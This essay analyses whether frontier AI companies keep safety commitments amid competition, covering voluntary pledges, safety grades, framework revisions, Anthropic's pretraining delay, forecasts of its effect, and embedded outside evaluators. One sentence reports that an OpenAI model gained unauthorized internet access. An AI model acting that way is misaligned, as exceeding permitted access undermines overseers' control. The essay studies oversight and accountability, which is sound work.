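Some people conclude that competition will override whatever individuals come to believe. In their view, an argument, an accident or a petition may convince a chief executive to slow down for a few weeks, but then the company has to catch up or a less careful one will take its place. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, named domestic and foreign competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to the slowdown that company heads endorsed in September.

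Others think a public commitment is embarrassing to abandon and can lead rivals to follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to lead makes its rivals race too. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

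Both sides could be right about different situations. Suppose two companies can each train a new model now or spend three months on safety first. If each would rather start now even when it is certain the other will wait, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises will fail and only a penalty can hold them back. If each would rather wait as long as the other does, and starts early only for fear of being left behind, they are in an assurance game, where reliable information about each other may be enough. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* to create "common knowledge" were treating the industry as an assurance game.

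### Scores for promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have people probe their models for dangers before release, to report what each model could do, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

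In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here means that a company had disclosed nothing that counted, and a company can have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check the promise than that companies broke it. The high scores are weak evidence that the promise changed behavior, since OpenAI might have done much of the same work without it. Scoring the companies before July 2023 as well would have helped to separate the promise's effect from what they were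 already doing.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, grades companies on a wider range of practices. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, eight outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

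OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades had each risen by one step since the July edition, which is consistent with a race to the top. But the institute had also changed some indicators, and a company can improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does. The grades are expert opinions of a company's disclosures, so they are weaker evidence than a record of what its staff did.

### How safety frameworks spread

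Written safety frameworks are the best example of one company's practice spreading to others. A framework names the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the protections it will require if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that February, and xAI released a draft. METR, which had helped develop the idea, later counted 12 companies with a framework. By then 20 companies had signed the Seoul promise, so not all of them had kept it.

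Anthropic credits its own example for how quickly OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. That is plausible, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. The cluster of frameworks published in February 2025 seems to have resulted more from a deadline the companies had agreed to in front of governments than from competition for recruits. That still supports the broader claim that public promises matter, because no law required the companies to meet the deadline.

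### Three retreats

The same companies have also rewritten their promises:

| Document | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles | 2018: Google will not pursue AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: no list of banned uses. Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
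| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | December 2023: OpenAI will release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | April 2025: OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: Anthropic will pause training of more powerful models if it can't keep up with the required safety measures | February 2026: Anthropic sets itself public goals and publishes regular risk reports. The strictest measures become recommendations for the whole industry |

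Google's pledge on weapons, which its employees had won, lasted more than six years. To explain why it ended, Demis Hassabis and another Google executive cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then, OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military use, in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had made models available to American defense agencies that November. The sequence fits the view that one company can't keep a costly commitment for long when its competitors don't share it, although Google also had ordinary commercial reasons to want defense contracts.

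OpenAI reasoned that a reckless release by a rival would raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. Its clause would let it relax its requirements after such a release, but only if it confirms that the situation has really changed, says publicly that it is relaxing them, judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

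Exceptions of this kind spread much as the frameworks had. Anthropic had put a similar one in a footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did. In an assurance game, "we will if you will" is a sensible promise, and probably more believable than a promise to stop unconditionally. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough, and it has an incentive to conclude that they aren't.

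Anthropic's revision is the most direct evidence for the pessimists. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. The company also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security by itself. It kept a narrower promise to consider delay if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Nobody at the company said it had become less worried, so its leaders' beliefs seem to have stayed much the same even though it weakened the commitment based on them.

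In the same week, however, Anthropic kept another commitment by refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon later that day, and Anthropic still kept the limits. Anthropic lost customers by refusing, but its research didn't slow, as it would have during a pause in training. A company may find it easier to give up revenue than to fall behind its competitors. The limits were also specific enough that anyone would notice if Anthropic abandoned them.

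### Anthropic's delay

Nine months after weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic still delayed a model. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives the main aims as better protection of the model's weights and better alignment.

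Other steps came with the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved. Models that Anthropic released on November 9 remain on sale.

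Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had urged every frontier company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own failure, so a rival's accident may have had some influence on the delay.

It is uncertain how far the delay will set Anthropic back. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.

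Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, and they rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Ortutay gives no cause for the rise, and one day's trading proves little. If markets or customers reward caution, that would support Amodei's case for a race to the top, which depends on responsible companies gaining something. It would also make the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept a real loss.

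One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception that blatant. Both comments are speculation, but the question is a good one, because outsiders haven't seen what the company planned before the announcement and so can't compare those plans with what it did.

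There is also no clear evidence yet that the delay has led rivals to do the same. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards while defending competition as a source of progress. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they also wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates OpenAI's delay to September, after one of its models had gained unauthorized internet access, so it can't have been a response to Anthropic.

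### What the estimate of two to three days measures

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

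The estimate is so low because Anthropic has postponed only one training run. Staff can continue their research by testing ideas with the models they have, and much of that work will still be useful in January.

Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group modeled both, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a separate analysis with the same model:

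| Step | What it would postpone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
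| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waits have a larger effect because they would apply repeatedly, while the pretraining delay happens once. These figures are generous, though. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All the figures also depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, which nobody can yet check against events, and Lifland stresses that the range around his medians is wide.

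The estimate of two to three days measures only time. It doesn't measure progress on the main reasons for the delay: making Anthropic's weights harder to steal in January, aligning the next model better, and making a rival or a legislature more willing to act because Anthropic went first. A company could gain much more safety from six weeks of security work that postponed nothing than from a year-long delay in which it kept working as before.

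The figure is still a fair test of Amodei's larger argument. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Both the delay and the waits are much shorter than that. He also wrote that slowing the whole frontier would require coordination between companies, some of which is legally difficult without government support, and then between countries. Lifland thinks many years are needed, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to help get that agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

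### Evaluators inside the companies

If companies would slow down if they could trust one another, someone has to be able to check that they have slowed down. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

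OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a better example of one company following another than the training delay, since OpenAI acted about two months after Amodei's promise. But OpenAI may also have had reasons other than rivalry. Between the two events, companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI had its own incidents to answer for.

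METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report under these arrangements, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to list what was missing where it could, so readers could tell roughly how much of the conclusion they had to take on trust.

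Before the team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't do the job. Some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts company employees. Gyges also thought it had too few people. The most serious objection is that METR lacks authority, because Anthropic could end its access at any time, whereas a bank can't make its supervisors leave. Ending access would be conspicuous, which offers some protection, but Anthropic has already shown that it will revise a prominent commitment despite criticism.

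### What to look for by December 2027

Most of these steps are only weeks old, so they can't yet reach the highest level of evidence, a difference that lasts. Within a year, outsiders could learn a good deal more:

| Step | Evidence that it held |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Evaluators confirm when the run was due to start, when it started, and what Anthropic had improved in between |
| Pause on general releases | Anthropic publishes tests of its improved classifiers before or alongside its next frontier model |
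| 14-day wait | Internal records, checked by evaluators, show that Anthropic observed it for every model it covers |
| Transfer of more than 100 staff | Most of them still work on safety or security |
| Embedded evaluators | They still have access at both companies, and have published findings that the companies would have preferred to keep private |
| Written frameworks | New versions keep the protections in the old ones, or give a public reason for each one removed |

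The pretraining delay currently has the weakest test. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security wasn't satisfactory by January, but the company would be judging its own work. If Anthropic told METR beforehand what "satisfactory" meant, METR could report whether the company met that standard before ending the delay.

Rivals' behavior would help show which kind of game the companies are playing. If another frontier company delays a model without having had an accident that would explain it, and lets evaluators confirm the delay, the assurance game becomes more plausible. The hardest case would be a competitor releasing a clearly stronger model while Anthropic's own was still waiting for better classifiers. Anthropic's records from the following weeks would then show whether it finished the classifiers before releasing its model.
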